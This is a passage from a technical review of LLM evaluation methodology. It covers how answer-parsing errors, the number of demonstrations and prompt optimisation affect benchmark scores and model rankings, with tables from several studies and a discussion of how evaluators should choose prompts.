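Dwivedi and Soni first scored the outputs with a program that often failed to find an answer in Llama 3.3 70B's responses. Correcting the program changed the results greatly.

| k | Unreadable answers, old program | Unreadable answers, new program | Macro-F1, old program | Macro-F1, new program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
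| 2 | 62.0% | 0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 2% | 0.256 | 0.785 |

Between zero and five demonstrations, the score fell by 0.54 with the old scoring program and by 0.12 with the new one, so more than three-quarters of the apparent fall came from the scoring. Between zero and two demonstrations, the score fell by 0.43 with the old program and by 0.27 with the new one, so parsing explains a little over a third of the original fall.

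Even the corrected scores are doubtful, because the code that Dwivedi and Soni print does not fit their explanation. The old program looked for a topic's name anywhere in the output, ignoring capitals, so it would have found "World", "Sports" or "Business" wherever the new program does. The new program could recover only variant spellings of "Science/Technology", the correct topic for about a quarter of the stories, yet it supposedly recovered 62% of all answers at k = 2. Their example of an unreadable answer is a sentence that ends in "World", which the old program would have read correctly. The sentence also exceeds their 20-token output limit.

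The new program accepts the first topic name it finds. If the model began by explaining that a story was about the business side of football, the program would record "Business" whatever the model concluded. Misread answers may therefore account for some of the remaining fall to 0.635, but checking this would require the raw outputs.

Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, avoided parsing by treating each model's most probable allowed label as its answer. The five small models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each k above one, the researchers averaged over ten random sets of demonstrations, which also reduces the effect of chance in choosing them.

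Large swings remained. On the dataset MNLI, Phi-4-mini gave nearly the same label to everything when it had one demonstration, and it stayed poor with up to five. With 15, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.806, almost level with the best model, Gemma 2, at 0.809. Three of the other models hardly changed with k on the same data. The best k across all models and datasets ranged from 1 to 15. (The prompts with demonstrations also worded the question differently from those without, so the comparisons with k = 0 are less clean than the others.)

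Parsing can create or exaggerate a swing in scores, but some models do respond erratically to small numbers of demonstrations. An average over models can hide this. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), mean macro-F1 rose from 0.351 with no demonstrations to 0.356 with four and 0.406 with 12, but Qwen3-8B did best with four, and Llama 3.1 8B did worse with four than with none.

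### Many demonstrations or a few good ones

Wan and colleagues also tested whether adding more random demonstrations could replace the search for good ones. They used the seed instruction throughout and averaged over the BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 63.1 |
| 1 random | 62.4 | 68.7 |
| 3 random | 66.9 | 71.1 |
| 5 random | 66.8 | 71.4 |
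| 10 random | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| 20 random | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| 3 chosen by mutation | 72.9 | 75.8 |

Most of the gain from random demonstrations came from the first three, and 20 did worse than ten. Three chosen demonstrations scored 4 to 5 points higher than the best-performing number of random ones. But the pool of demonstrations was small. On a task where PaLM 2 answered 29% of questions correctly, 50 validation questions would supply only about 15 bootstrapped demonstrations, so a prompt could not include 20 different ones.

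Wan and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5 Flash every available demonstration in the prompt, which would be nearly 40 for a typical task. The average was 80.43%, compared with 82.42% for three demonstrations chosen by mutation and 83.25% for three chosen by random search. They take this as evidence that selecting demonstrations still matters for models that accept long prompts.

The result depends heavily on *web_of_lies*, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 93% on them with no demonstrations, 99% with three random ones and 52%, about the same as guessing, with all available demonstrations. Without that task, using all demonstrations averages 81.6%, against 81.7% for mutation and 82.6% for random search. A large prompt was about as good as a carefully chosen small one on most tasks, but much worse on one. That is a reason to test a long prompt before relying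 on it, but weaker evidence that long prompts are worse in general.

In a follow-up study, *From Few to Many*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at why larger sets help. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro many random subsets of a pool of demonstrations and recorded its accuracy with each. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts accuracy from the demonstrations included, and used it to rank the demonstrations by influence. Finally, they built some prompts from the top of the ranking and others from the bottom.

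On *disambiguation_qa*, a task about what a pronoun refers to, fewer than 20 of the top demonstrations did almost as well as all 42. On *geometric_shapes*, the top ten did at least as well as the bottom 30, and adding lower-ranked ones eventually lowered accuracy. With random sets, accuracy on *geometric_shapes* kept rising with k. A large random set probably helps partly because it is more likely to contain the few demonstrations that matter, as in the rare-rule example.

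Large sets can still be useful. Wan, Zhou and colleagues had the model rewrite the reasoning in the whole pool of demonstrations, using the best few as a guide. The rewritten demonstrations outperformed the originals at every value of k. More demonstrations can help if the additional ones are good, and a program can fix those with poor reasoning.

Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, found that choosing demonstrations for their similarity to the question matters less as the number of demonstrations grows. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash up to 200 demonstrations, chosen either this way or at random. Random selection roughly caught up on three of four datasets. On the fourth, it was still improving at 200 demonstrations, because it takes many random demonstrations to cover that dataset's 50 labels.

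### When more demonstrations lower the score

Several studies have pushed k into the hundreds, usually with small open models, and found that accuracy can fall. Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdapShot*, report these scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Dataset | k = 0 | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.203 | 0.541 | 0.780 | 0.768 | 0.667 |
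| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.169 | 0.484 | 0.488 | 0.542 | 0.550 |
| MathQA (mathematical word problems) | 0.012 | 0.350 | 0.483 | 0.232 | out of memory |

QNLI and CoLA are two-way choices, so guessing would score about 0.5 on QNLI. A score of 0.203 means the model mostly failed to answer in the exact form the scoring required. Much of the early rise therefore came from correct formatting, which a better instruction might have produced without demonstrations. Formatting seems less likely to explain the later fall on QNLI, because by then the model had hundreds of examples of the right form.

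*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) also found that accuracy rose, peaked and then declined in four small models as demonstrations were added. The accuracy of two Qwen models designed for very long inputs dropped sharply beyond 900 examples. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), however, performance on tasks with open-ended answers tended to keep improving from 4 to 128 random demonstrations. On MNLI, Qwen2.5-7B went from the best of the tested models with 4 demonstrations to the worst with 128.

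Such declines may occur because a larger set of demonstrations includes more bad ones, but prompt length alone can evidently lower scores too. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), high-quality demonstrations helped considerably when the prompt was short, but scores fell below both comparison methods as it grew longer.

If a better instruction does not improve accuracy when the prompt contains 500 demonstrations, the demonstrations may have made it redundant, or the model may be using every part of the long prompt badly. Average accuracy does not distinguish these explanations.

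### Studies that vary the instruction as well

The shot-count curves above can't show how the instruction's value changes with the number of demonstrations because, apart from the rewording by Dikaios and colleagues, they keep the instruction fixed. Only a few studies vary both the instruction and the number of demonstrations, and most of them use two or three values of k. InstructEval found that differences between instructions mostly shrank once demonstrations were present, but it compared prompts with and without demonstrations and did not trace a curve.

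Wan and colleagues' results for Gemini 1.5 Flash come closest for optimised instructions. The table gives the gain over the seed instruction in percentage points.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | APE | ProTeGi | ProTeGi, without *web_of_lies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Three random | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| All available | 0.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

On every task except *web_of_lies*, the gains from ProTeGi and APE shrink steadily as the number of demonstrations grows. ProTeGi's gain across all 26 tasks seems to recover when the prompt contains all the demonstrations, but only because the seed instruction's score collapsed to 52% on *web_of_lies*, while ProTeGi's instruction scored 98.5%.

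The effect of adding demonstrations differs by task. On *disambiguation_qa*, ProTeGi's instruction added 25 points with no demonstrations, 12 with three and 4.5 with all of them. On *movie_recommendation*, where the model picks the film most similar to a given list, it added 12 points with none and 22 with three or all. Perhaps a few lists of films don't make clear what the dataset counts as similar. However, as in the earlier grids, a better instruction may also have come with better demonstrations.

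Tong and colleagues varied k much more finely, from 1 to 50, but with a very simple instruction. They had Qwen3-235B-A22B add two three-digit numbers. In one version, the demonstrations all used a multiplication sign but gave the sums as answers. In another, each demonstration had a randomly chosen wrong sign. With the consistent wrong sign, the probability of the correct digits fluctuated widely at first and then settled as k grew, but with varying signs it still fluctuated at high k.

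This fits their theory, in which a fixed misleading instruction does a fixed amount of harm, while a new one in every demonstration adds to the harm each time. But the experiment used one addition problem, and it measured how much each extra demonstration changed the answer, not how much accuracy a better instruction would add. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) describes a nearly identical experiment with a more direct measure, the sensitivity of the output to the instruction's own tokens, which fell as k increased when the sign was consistent and rose when it varied. The two experiments are too alike to count as independent evidence.

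Other comparisons cover less of the range:

- Lim and Lim compared 20 models at k = 0 and k = 3. The range between a model's highest and lowest scores shrank in only ten of them, so three demonstrations did not reliably make models less sensitive to the form of the prompt.
- *Meta-Tool* (2026) tested a small model's use of software tools. It averaged 3.5% with neither documentation nor examples, about 27% with documentation alone, 35% after one example was added and 47% after five. There is no score for examples without documentation, so the value of the documentation at k = 5 is unknown.
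- Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, compared two layouts for the prompt and its examples at k = 0 and k = 10. A reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash benefited from examples in one layout and gained little or got worse in the other.

Every prompt in the task that Fioravanti and colleagues used stated an unusual rule, that addition comes before multiplication, so 3 + 2 × 4 is 20. On the easiest problems, the ordinary version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.5% with no examples and 90.5% with ten random ones. The instruction had already supplied the rule, so the examples must have helped the model apply it. Scores levelled off at around ten examples and mostly declined beyond 50. Testing the instruction's value would require removing the rule and seeing how many examples could replace it.

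### A crossed experiment

To decide between the predictions, a researcher would need to vary the instruction and the number of demonstrations independently on a task with a known rare rule. Three instructions would be enough: one that only names the task, an optimised one that states the rule, and a copy of the optimised one with the rule deleted. Comparing the last two would separate the value of the rule from that of better wording.

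All three instructions should use the same demonstrations, written once rather than bootstrapped separately under each instruction. There should also be several sets of demonstrations for each k. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) is a good example of this. It used ten fixed sets at each k from 1 to 32, shared them across all questions and balanced the labels where possible, but it used only one instruction template.

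For each k of 3, 10, 20 and 50, half of the sets should contain no case of the rule and half should contain at least two. This separates the effect of the number of demonstrations from the effect of what they show. With ten sets of each kind, plus the prompts without demonstrations, the design needs 243 prompts. The test set could have 300 ordinary questions and 300 that the rule covers, scored separately. That comes to about 146,000 short answers per model, which is affordable for a small model and expensive but possible for a large one. Demonstrations may harm reasoning models, so the test is worth running with reasoning both on and off.

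Both views predict that the gap between instructions will shrink as k rises on the ordinary questions, but they differ on the questions the rule covers. If the instruction supplies information that the demonstrations lack, stating the rule should help nearly as much at k = 50 as at k = 0 when no demonstration shows it, and much less when two or more do. If stating the rule helps less at k = 50 even when no demonstration shows it, the cause is that the model is following the instruction less, not that the demonstrations make it redundant. Testing a prompt with three demonstrations, padded with unrelated text to the length of a 50-demonstration prompt, would show whether length alone causes this.

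## How much the choice of prompt changes scores and rankings

People mostly use benchmarks to compare models, and a prompt changes the ranking only when it helps some models more than others. Two studies measured how often this happens. One ran six models under five kinds of prompt, and the other optimised a separate prompt for each of five models.

### Six models under five kinds of prompt

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a benchmarking framework whose public leaderboards usually give every model the same prompt. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali and colleagues at Stanford ran six models on seven HELM benchmarks, three general (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and GSM8K) and four medical. The table gives accuracy averaged over all models and benchmarks.

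| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| HELM's own prompt, with no demonstrations and no request to reason | 60.5 |
| The same instruction in DSPy's layout | 61.4 |
| DSPy's layout with a request to reason step by step | 66.2 |
| The same, with up to three demonstrations chosen by random search | 66.5 |
| The same, with instruction and demonstrations both optimised by MIPROv2 | 66.2 |

Using the best of the five prompts for each model raises the average score by about 6 points over HELM's prompt. Nearly 5 of those points came from asking for a chain of thought and about 1 from the new layout. The two optimised prompts averaged 66.3 between them, so searching for demonstrations and instructions added almost nothing further.

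Aali and colleagues tested optimised prompts with and without a reasoning step on MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations from patient notes. Including the step raised Qwen3 4B's average score across the prompts from 8.7% to 21.7%, and GPT-4o's from 19.9% to 26.8%. Scores also varied less between prompts when the model reasoned. These results fit the earlier suggestion that the gains from instructions and demonstrations overlap because either can get a model to reason.

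The searches were too small to show that optimisation is generally useless after chain of thought. Random search ran 16 trials and MIPROv2 ran 13, and the searches compared prompts on at most 100 validation questions. MMLU-Pro had only 35, which gives a score near 70% a standard error of almost 8 points. A search that noisy can easily pick a bad prompt, and on MMLU-Pro Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% with MIPROv2's prompt and 68.5% with the plain request to reason. Optimisation did help on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where Qwen3 4B scored 75.3% with chain of thought, 78.4% with GEPA and 78.8% with MIPROv2.

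Some scores also changed by much more than the 1-point average for the new layout, and in both directions. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 40.4% to 55.8% on GPQA with the same instruction in a different layout, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 84.0% to 77.3% on GSM8K.

### A reasoning model against models that answered directly

The best prompt raised Qwen3 4B's average by 12.6 points, o3 Mini's by 2.3, and the other four models' by 4.8 to 7.0. o3 Mini, the only reasoning model in the study, already reasoned under HELM's prompt, and its best average came from the new layout without any request to reason.

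The baseline leaderboard compared one model that reasoned with five that mostly answered directly. This difference explains several of the changes below, though whether it makes the comparison unfair depends on what the leaderboard is for. The last column uses each model's best prompt.

| Benchmark | Models | HELM's prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1 / 76.3 | 78.4 / 80.6 |
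| MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 / 21.0 | 34.7 / 35.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.3 70B / Qwen3 4B | 64.7 / 44.9 | 68.5 / 68.6 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash / GPT-4o | 84.0 / 81.1 | 84.2 / 90.7 |

The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks, but the changes are not equally convincing. On MMLU-Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0.8 points behind o3 Mini to 2.2 points ahead, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap both times. The reversal doesn't depend on picking each model's best prompt, though. Claude led by 3.5 to 4.5 points under all three prompts that asked for reasoning, and by 1.4 points when GEPA wrote the instructions. (These comparisons all use the same questions, so they are not independent confirmations.)

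On MedCalc-Bench, Claude's final lead of 0.6 points is too small to be meaningful, but o3 Mini's earlier 13-point lead disappeared, and that change is far too large to be sampling error. The same is true of the loss of Llama 3.3 70B's 20-point lead over Qwen3 4B, a model about one-eighteenth its size. In both cases, the evidence that the gap changed is much stronger than the evidence that the ranking did.

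The prompt mattered much less to the overall ranking. By average score over all seven benchmarks, the six models rank in the same order under HELM's prompt and under the best prompts: o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 4B. But the gap between first and last shrank from 23 points under HELM's prompt to 13 under the best prompts, so someone choosing a cheap model would have learned that Qwen3 4B was much closer to the others than it had seemed.

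Aali and colleagues chose each model's best prompt by its test score, which slightly exaggerates the gains, and they ran each search only once. They also capped outputs at under 200 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning short. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never scored above 84% on GSM8K, while Qwen3 4B reached 92%, a gap that is unlikely to reflect their relative ability at school arithmetic.

### Optimising the prompt for each model separately

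Sadjoli and colleagues, at SAP and Stanford, considered a company choosing a model for a product. The company will usually tune the prompt to whichever model it picks, so it needs to know which model is best after tuning. The researchers tested five models from 2024, which they call A to E for confidentiality. They used TextGrad to optimise instructions on three public datasets and five of SAP's own, and MIPRO to optimise instructions and demonstrations together on the three public datasets.

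These are the GSM8K scores before and after instruction optimisation.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| B | 85.0 | 89.7 |
| C | 80.7 | 85.7 |
| D | 81.3 | 93.0 |
| E | 81.3 | 88.7 |

Model B was the best choice before optimisation and Model D was the best afterwards. To compare whole rankings, Sadjoli and colleagues use *Kendall's tau*. It takes every pair of models and counts how many pairs are in the same order in both rankings (C) and how many are in opposite orders (D). For n models without ties,

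tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

The denominator is the number of pairs. Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 on average if they are unrelated. Five models make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.8.

On GSM8K, five pairs of models kept their order and four reversed. Models D and E were tied in the first ranking, and correcting for ties changes the denominator from 10 to √(10 × 9), or 9.49. Kendall's tau is therefore 1/9.49, or 0.11, so the first ranking barely predicted the second.

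| Dataset | Test questions | Tau, instructions optimised | Tau, instructions and demonstrations optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 300 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 500 | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| MMLU, five subjects | 833 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Routing requests to a digital assistant | 158 | 0.95 | not tested |
| Answering from help documents | 61 | 0.53 | not tested |
| Answering as a consultant | 74 | −0.40 | not tested |
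| Turning requests into database queries | 56 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Extracting data from delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 | not tested |
| **Average** | | **0.23** | **0.36** |

On the three datasets that have both values, instruction optimisation alone averaged 0.13. Three datasets are far too few to conclude that adding demonstrations keeps rankings more stable. The two columns also have different starting points, since the second compares against a prompt that already contained random demonstrations. Most of the difference comes from OpenbookQA and MMLU, and the MMLU values can't be checked because most of the scores printed for it are identical to those for GSM8K.

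### Why the rankings moved so much

The same calculation for the HELM study gives a much higher tau. Tau between the rankings under HELM's prompt and under the best prompts averages 0.75 over the seven benchmarks, with values of 0.33 on GSM8K and 1 on two of the medical benchmarks.

The most likely reason for the contrast is that Sadjoli and colleagues tested models with similar scores. On GSM8K, all five started within 4.3 points of each other, and with 300 questions each score has a standard error of about 2 points. On OpenbookQA, the optimised scores all fell between 94.8% and 97.2%. When scores are this close, almost any change to the prompt can reorder the models, even if it makes none of them better in general. The HELM study had a wider range of models, from a small open one to a strong reasoning model, so most pairs had scores too far apart for their order to change.

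The consultant task, which has the lowest tau in the table, shows how small a change in scores can reorder the models. GPT-4o rated each answer from one to five, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–100%. Before optimisation, Models D and E scored 61.1% and 60.5%, a total difference of two rating steps across 74 answers. Four of the five models were within seven steps of each other.

Tau is also very noisy with so few models. Two unrelated rankings of five models have an expected tau of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.41. If the eight datasets were independent, the average of eight such values would have a standard deviation of 0.14. The observed average of 0.23 is only 1.6 times that, so it is weak evidence that the old rankings predict the new ones at all.

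SAP's database-query dataset contained only 56 examples. The researchers used 54 of them for optimisation and tested on all 56, so the optimiser had access to nearly all the test questions. Model E's rise from 62.5% to 72.6% on that dataset is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much it would improve on new requests.

On the two question-answering tasks, GPT-4o both critiqued the instructions to improve them and scored the answers. The optimised instruction for help documents asks for definitions, numbered steps, a summary and an invitation to ask more. GPT-4o may rate answers with these features more highly than a customer would. In one example that Sadjoli and colleagues present as an improvement, the user asks how to save a quotation. The longer answer says there is no separate step for saving, which contradicts the reference answer.

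### Gains from being marked correctly

Many of the largest score changes came from how the models presented their answers. The scoring program for GSM8K took the last whole number in the output. In one example, Model D correctly worked out that Tom had 91 trees, but it ended with "Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years", so the program recorded 10. The optimised instruction told the model to put the final answer prominently at the end. This must account for some of Model D's 12-point gain, though the paper doesn't report how much.

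Model B's score on the delivery notes rose from 24.6% to 73.1% when the prompt was optimised. Sadjoli and colleagues show it returning empty values before optimisation and filling them in afterwards. Optimisation can also make a model stop following the required answer format. Model A scored 97.4% on OpenbookQA with random demonstrations but 85.4% after MIPRO optimised the prompt, partly because it sometimes reasoned its way to the right option without giving the letter.

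Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that most reported sensitivity to prompts is of this kind. They ran seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers both with conventional programs and with another language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. They measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's correlation, which, like tau, is 1 for identical rankings. For the four open models, the average agreement between templates changed with the scoring method as follows.

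| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On mathematics problems, where the conventional program could recognise equivalent expressions, all seven models had nearly the same agreement under both methods (0.96). This is good evidence that bad scoring can make rankings look much less stable than they are. But for the multiple-choice benchmarks in the table, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the options rather than reading an answer, so switching methods also changed how the models answered.

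Some sensitivity to wording remains even with careful marking. When human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 GPQA questions, only 52% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. The average score can still be stable, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The templates were paraphrases of one another, so the study doesn't show what happens when a prompt adds a request to reason or a set of demonstrations.

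Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, also found that the scoring method mattered more than the wording. Twelve open models answered the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 setups, which varied the order of the options, the format of the prompt and the scoring method. Google's gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89%, depending on the setup. Four models came first under at least one setup, but two of them won 24 of the 26 between them, usually by around a hundred questions or more. The other two won once each, by one question and three questions.

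Models can also lose accuracy when the scoring stays the same. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray spaces and quotation marks to benchmark questions, or paraphrased them. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases where only two closely matched models swapped places, and the rankings before and after were still fairly similar. Without demonstrations, their average correlation ranged from 0.63 for the most disruptive change to 0.91 for the least. Rankings were generally steadier when the prompt contained demonstrations. Larger commercial models lost accuracy too. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3.

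### Prompt effects compared with differences between models

In one study of competition mathematics, however, changing the prompt had less effect than changing the model. For *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) entered AIMO 3, a contest in which a program has five hours to solve 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The program made eight attempts at each problem and chose an answer by vote. With the standard prompt, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Nitarach also tried prompts that told the model to start from small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first, as well as several mixtures of these strategies. None reliably beat the standard prompt, and Nitarach estimates that changing prompts moves the score by about 2 points either way. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, with the same number of attempts,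 averaged 31.0, about 8 points lower.

The ratio of 4 to 1 is only a rough guide. The standard prompt's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems between runs, so most of the prompt effects can't be distinguished from chance. A strategy of writing code first scored 41, then 38 and 34 when repeated. Some prompts did worse than the summary suggests, such as classifying the problem first, which scored 36. The smaller model's average comes from only three runs, which scored 35, 28 and 30. Nitarach also compared only instructions telling capable reasoning models how to approach a problem, with no demonstrations or automatic search. These models already reasoned at length, which removes the largest source of improvement in the HELM study.

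The ratio of the prompt effect to the model effect also depends on which models are compared. gpt-oss-120b has about six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b, and the score gap between two rival models of similar size would usually be much smaller. *MÖVE* (2026) tested 15 models on German public-sector tasks. Changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Yet some models in the middle of the ranking moved several places, because a change of 0.01 or 0.02 was enough to pass several others.

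A better prompt for each model reverses the order of two neighbours in a ranking only if the lower one gains more than the higher one by more than the gap between them. In the HELM averages, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 6.1 points, and Claude gained 2.7 points more than o3 Mini from its best prompt, so o3 Mini stayed ahead. Llama 3.3 70B also stayed ahead of Qwen3 4B, which trailed by 9.4 points and gained 5.6 more. On single benchmarks, the differences in gain were often larger than the gaps, which is why the order changed on five of them but not overall.

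In the HELM study's 30 average scores (six models under five prompts), differences between models account for 75% of the variance, differences between prompts for 18%, and particular combinations of model and prompt for the remaining 7%. Among just the three prompts that asked for reasoning, differences between prompts account for less than 1%. These percentages would differ with another set of models or prompts.

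The effect of the prompt also depends on what is being measured. On creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 41% to the model. For fluency, the shares were 4% and 51%. Repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt accounted for another 34% of the variance in fluency, some of which would be wrongly attributed to the prompt or the model if each prompt were run only once. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared 58 prompts on six models in a rating task and found that the choice of model usually mattered more than the prompt, although Llama 4 Scout and Magistral did much better with a few of the prompts.

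Prompt choice can still change how newer models rank. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) optimised prompts for eight recent models on 559 chess puzzles. It ran each condition three times, which neither the HELM study nor the SAP study did. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started below two other models and overtook both after optimisation. Some optimisers found no better prompt and returned the original, so whether a model appears to benefit from optimisation can depend on which optimiser is used.

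## Which prompts an evaluator should use to measure capability

If a better prompt can move a model up a ranking, evaluators have to decide which prompts to test. People who ask what a model can do usually want to know about its best performance, not its performance under whatever prompt a benchmark happens to use. This suggests defining capability as a maximum:

C(M) = max S(M, P)

S(M, P) is the true accuracy of model M with prompt P, the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The maximum is over the allowed prompts that someone could find within a search budget. The allowed prompts might be instructions of up to 1,000 words with up to ten demonstrations, and the budget might be 32 candidate prompts.

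Every prompt an evaluator tries within those limits belongs to that set, so its true accuracy can't be higher than C. Sampling error aside, a measured score is therefore a lower bound on capability. A larger set or budget can raise C but not lower it, so a claim about capability is incomplete unless it specifies both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra makes a conditional claim of this kind when it states that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

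A lower bound is much better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that reliably writes a working exploit under one prompt has shown that it can. If a model fails under every prompt tried, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have missed a prompt that works.

### What an evaluator misses by testing only one part

Testing only instructions, or only demonstrations, restricts the allowed set. The amount missed follows from the two-by-two grid:

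S(both) − S(demonstrations only) = gain from the instruction alone + interaction

S(both) − S(instruction only) = gain from the demonstrations alone + interaction

In the toy case from the first section, the model scores 50 with neither, the instruction adds 10 points and the demonstrations add 15.

| Joint score | Interaction | Missed by testing only instructions | Missed by testing only demonstrations |
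|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +5 | 20 | 15 |
| 75 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| 70 | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| 65 | −10 | 5 | 0 |

If instructions and demonstrations are complements, testing either one alone badly understates what the model can do. If they are full substitutes, testing only demonstrations misses nothing, but testing only instructions still misses 5 points because demonstrations were the stronger method. An evaluator can therefore safely skip only the weaker method, and it is hard to know which that is without trying both. Wan and colleagues found sub-additive gains on PaLM 2, but testing only ProTeGi's instructions would still have missed 9 points, and testing only optimised demonstrations 4.

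### The same prompt for every model

A shared prompt takes little work to prepare, is easy to reproduce and is hard to tune in favour of one model. It also suits evaluations of ordinary use, since many users never tune a prompt. But it may happen to work much better for one model than another.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to apply the same scoring criteria to every model. Evaluators can use different prompts for different models if the aim is to find out what each one can do, because a prompt that works badly on a model "tells you little about what that model could do".

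Some benchmarks use demonstrations to make a shared prompt fairer. *CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) has 190 questions about simulated data from condensed matter physics. In nearly all of them, the model receives three example spectra with answers and has to analyse a fourth. Wong and colleagues chose this format so that scores would depend less on the evaluator's skill at prompting. They note that the examples take up about 100,000 tokens and the instructions a few hundred at most.

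The instructions define the terms, warn about noise and don't recommend a method. This is a better safeguard than the token count, which is not a convincing argument by itself because even the five-word prompt "Let's think step by step" can change scores greatly. Wong and colleagues also noticed in early tests that models sometimes repeated an answer from the examples, so they made sure no example had the same answer as the question.

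Even with fixed demonstrations, the evaluator's choices mattered a lot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model averaged 0.34 when it had to answer directly from the text. When Wong and colleagues supplied the data as files and let models run Python code, the best average rose to 0.46, about the same as the 0.45 scored by code a graduate student wrote over three days. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved greatly with code, while Qwen3 hardly changed. The demonstrations may have made the wording less important, but the comparison between models still depended on the setup.

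### A separate prompt for each model

A company that will tune its prompt before deployment should compare models after tuning, as Sadjoli and colleagues argue. They gave every model the same search budget. When tuning instructions, the optimiser took 24 steps, each based on five training questions, and checked each new instruction on up to 100 validation questions.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equally good prompts, because the same optimiser may suit some models better than others. In their study, some scores fell after optimisation. Under the definition above, trying more prompts can't reduce a model's capability, so a fall reflects either a poor search or noise.

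One inexpensive remedy is to pool the seed prompt with the prompts optimised for each model, run every model with all of them on validation questions, and keep the best prompt for each model. Sadjoli and colleagues did not test whether a prompt optimised for one model helps another, but it sometimes does. For example, GEPA's instructions for Qwen3 8B also worked well on GPT-4.1 Mini.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) describes a testbed at the software company EPAM that makes prompt optimisation part of model selection. Each application, such as a database migration tool or a documentation chatbot, serves as a probe with its own dataset and scoring. The testbed is designed to optimise the prompt for each probe and record the gain over a baseline prompt. This gain matters because a company may prefer a model that scores 80% immediately to one that needs a long prompt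 search to reach 81%.

Grynets and colleagues found that the effect of a prompt can depend on where a company uses it. One rewrite raised the accuracy of classifying users' requests by 4.6 points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 in a second and made no difference in a third. They therefore recommend storing the optimisation target with the result.

Optimising a prompt also makes faults in the scoring more serious, because the search will favour prompts that exploit them. When Grynets and colleagues checked 216 pieces of migrated database code against a real Oracle database, only 108 were demonstrably correct, and the migration system's own reports could overstate its success. A language model used as a judge in the same application changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to minimise randomness. Before starting any optimisation,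 they test the metric with a "null agent", which does no useful work. If that agent can score well, a better score from an optimised prompt is very weak evidence of capability.

### A spread of prompts

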